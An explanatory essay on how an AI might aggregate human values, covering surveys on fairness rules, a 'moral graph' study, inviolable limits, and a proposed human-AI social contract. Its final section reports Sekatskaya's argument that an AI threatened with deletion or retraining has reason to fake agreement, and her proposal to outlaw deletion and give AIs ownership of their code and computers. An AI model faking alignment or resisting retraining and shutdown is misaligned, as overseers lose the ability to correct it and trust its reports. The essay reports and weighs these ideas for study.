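When the sum and the product ranked different proposals first, people usually chose the one with the larger product. Moore and colleagues ran four versions of the survey, with 102 participants in each. In the three versions with charts, between 67% and 76% of responses favoured the product and between 11% and 18% favoured the sum. In the version with only numbers, 54% favoured the product, 17% favoured the sum, and the rest chose the third proposal. People also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to sums that subtracted a penalty for inequality.

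The version without charts is less convincing because some participants probably did not understand the choice. When both methods recommended the same proposal, people who saw only numbers chose it 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, people chose it between 64% and 76% of the time.

This early evidence from one survey of US adults suggests that many people would find an outcome fairer if the AI multiplied gains than if it added them. But the participants were judging between strangers, and nobody asked a member of a group that could have saved $101 whether they would accept $51. All three groups also wanted the same kind of thing, so the survey provides little evidence about disagreements between a vegetarian and a pepperoni eater, or between heretics and the people who want to punish them.

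### Which values people think are wiser

Another early study, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account and summarised what mattered to them on a card. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that situation. The result is a *moral graph*, a network linking each value to the ones participants judged wiser.

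The interviews are meant to elicit something more specific than a political position. Someone who favours abortion rights might want the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda. Someone who opposes them might want it to help her find people in her life with more experience. They may never agree about the law, but each could accept a chatbot that did both.

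Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided beforehand who counted as an expert.

This avoids part of what Yudkowsky disliked about weighting people by wisdom, because the participants compared values rather than people and the researchers didn't define wisdom for them. It also goes further than advance agreement, since people judged the finished graph.

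However, the participants had little to lose, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so nobody had to use a model trained on it. It is also easier to agree on how to advise one girl than on what every clinic may do, and the researchers say their approach isn't the best one for situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side wins and the other loses. About 55 of the 500 participants didn't call the graph fair. If those 55 cared far more than the others, the 89% approval could hide the most important disagreement.

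### Limits that no wish can override

Some people would accept an outcome only if certain things were never up for a vote. A reader told Yudkowsky in 2004 that he was uncomfortable with a procedure that didn't rule out coercion by a majority. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people who believe in them. He argued that a programmer who wrote his own list of rights into the AI would be doing what he wouldn't want al-Qaeda programmers to do with their list.

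*Position* takes the opposite view, that AI must be accurate, honest and lawful even if humanity's extrapolated wishes conflict with those limits. It answers the complaint that this is undemocratic by noting that a fair vote doesn't guarantee a good result, since majorities have often supported rules that exclude people. It concedes that the limits come from a particular cultural tradition, but argues that, unlike most values, they can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For example, people can check an AI's statements against the facts for accuracy and against its own internal estimates for honesty.

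The limits would still frustrate a lot of people. *Position* cites a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. A father there who asked an AI to help him get his daughter a hospital bed through a cousin wouldn't welcome a refusal. After extrapolation he might endorse the rule, because he would rather live in a country where nobody needs connections to get a bed. Until the hospitals improve, though, he could reasonably object that the rule leaves his daughter worse off for the sake of a reform that hasn't happened.

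Enemies should find a short list of limits easier to accept than a long one. The al-Qaeda programmers and their opponent would probably each like the other's AI to be accurate and honest, but they would never agree on a list that included equality for women. However, the limits that enemies can agree on may not protect anyone from the selfish majority. An AI could be accurate and honest, and operate under a predictable law, while helping people own artificial slaves. *Position* says that safety limits on harmful but lawful actions would remain. Those limits would have to protect the slaves, and people would have to agree on them too.

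### A contract with the AI

The artificial people in these examples never get to accept or refuse the outcome. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a social contract between humans and advanced AIs. She argues that an AI has a reason to fake agreement if its designers threaten to delete or retrain it unless it adopts their values. Her contract would make deletion a crime and give AIs ownership of their own code and the computers they need. In return, the AIs would pay taxes and obey the law.

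CEV treats the AI as a way to carry out humanity's wishes. If Sekatskaya is right, a sufficiently advanced AI is another party that must accept the outcome. Her contract might also protect the artificial people whom the 90% want to own, though she leaves open which systems would qualify for rights.

Sekatskaya hopes that AIs will come to share some human values, but thinks the contract could hold even if they don't. AIs would depend on humans for electricity and computer chips, would police one another, and would find war riskier than peace. In Rawls's terms this is a modus vivendi, and it would weaken if AIs learned to run the power stations themselves. She accepts that nothing can guarantee peace.

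Such a bargain also does least for those who have nothing to offer and can't fight back, such as caged chimpanzees or an artificial mind too simple to rebel. And humans would have to agree among themselves on what to offer the AIs. Sekatskaya leaves the exact terms to public debate, where people who want to own artificial minds would argue with people who want to free them.
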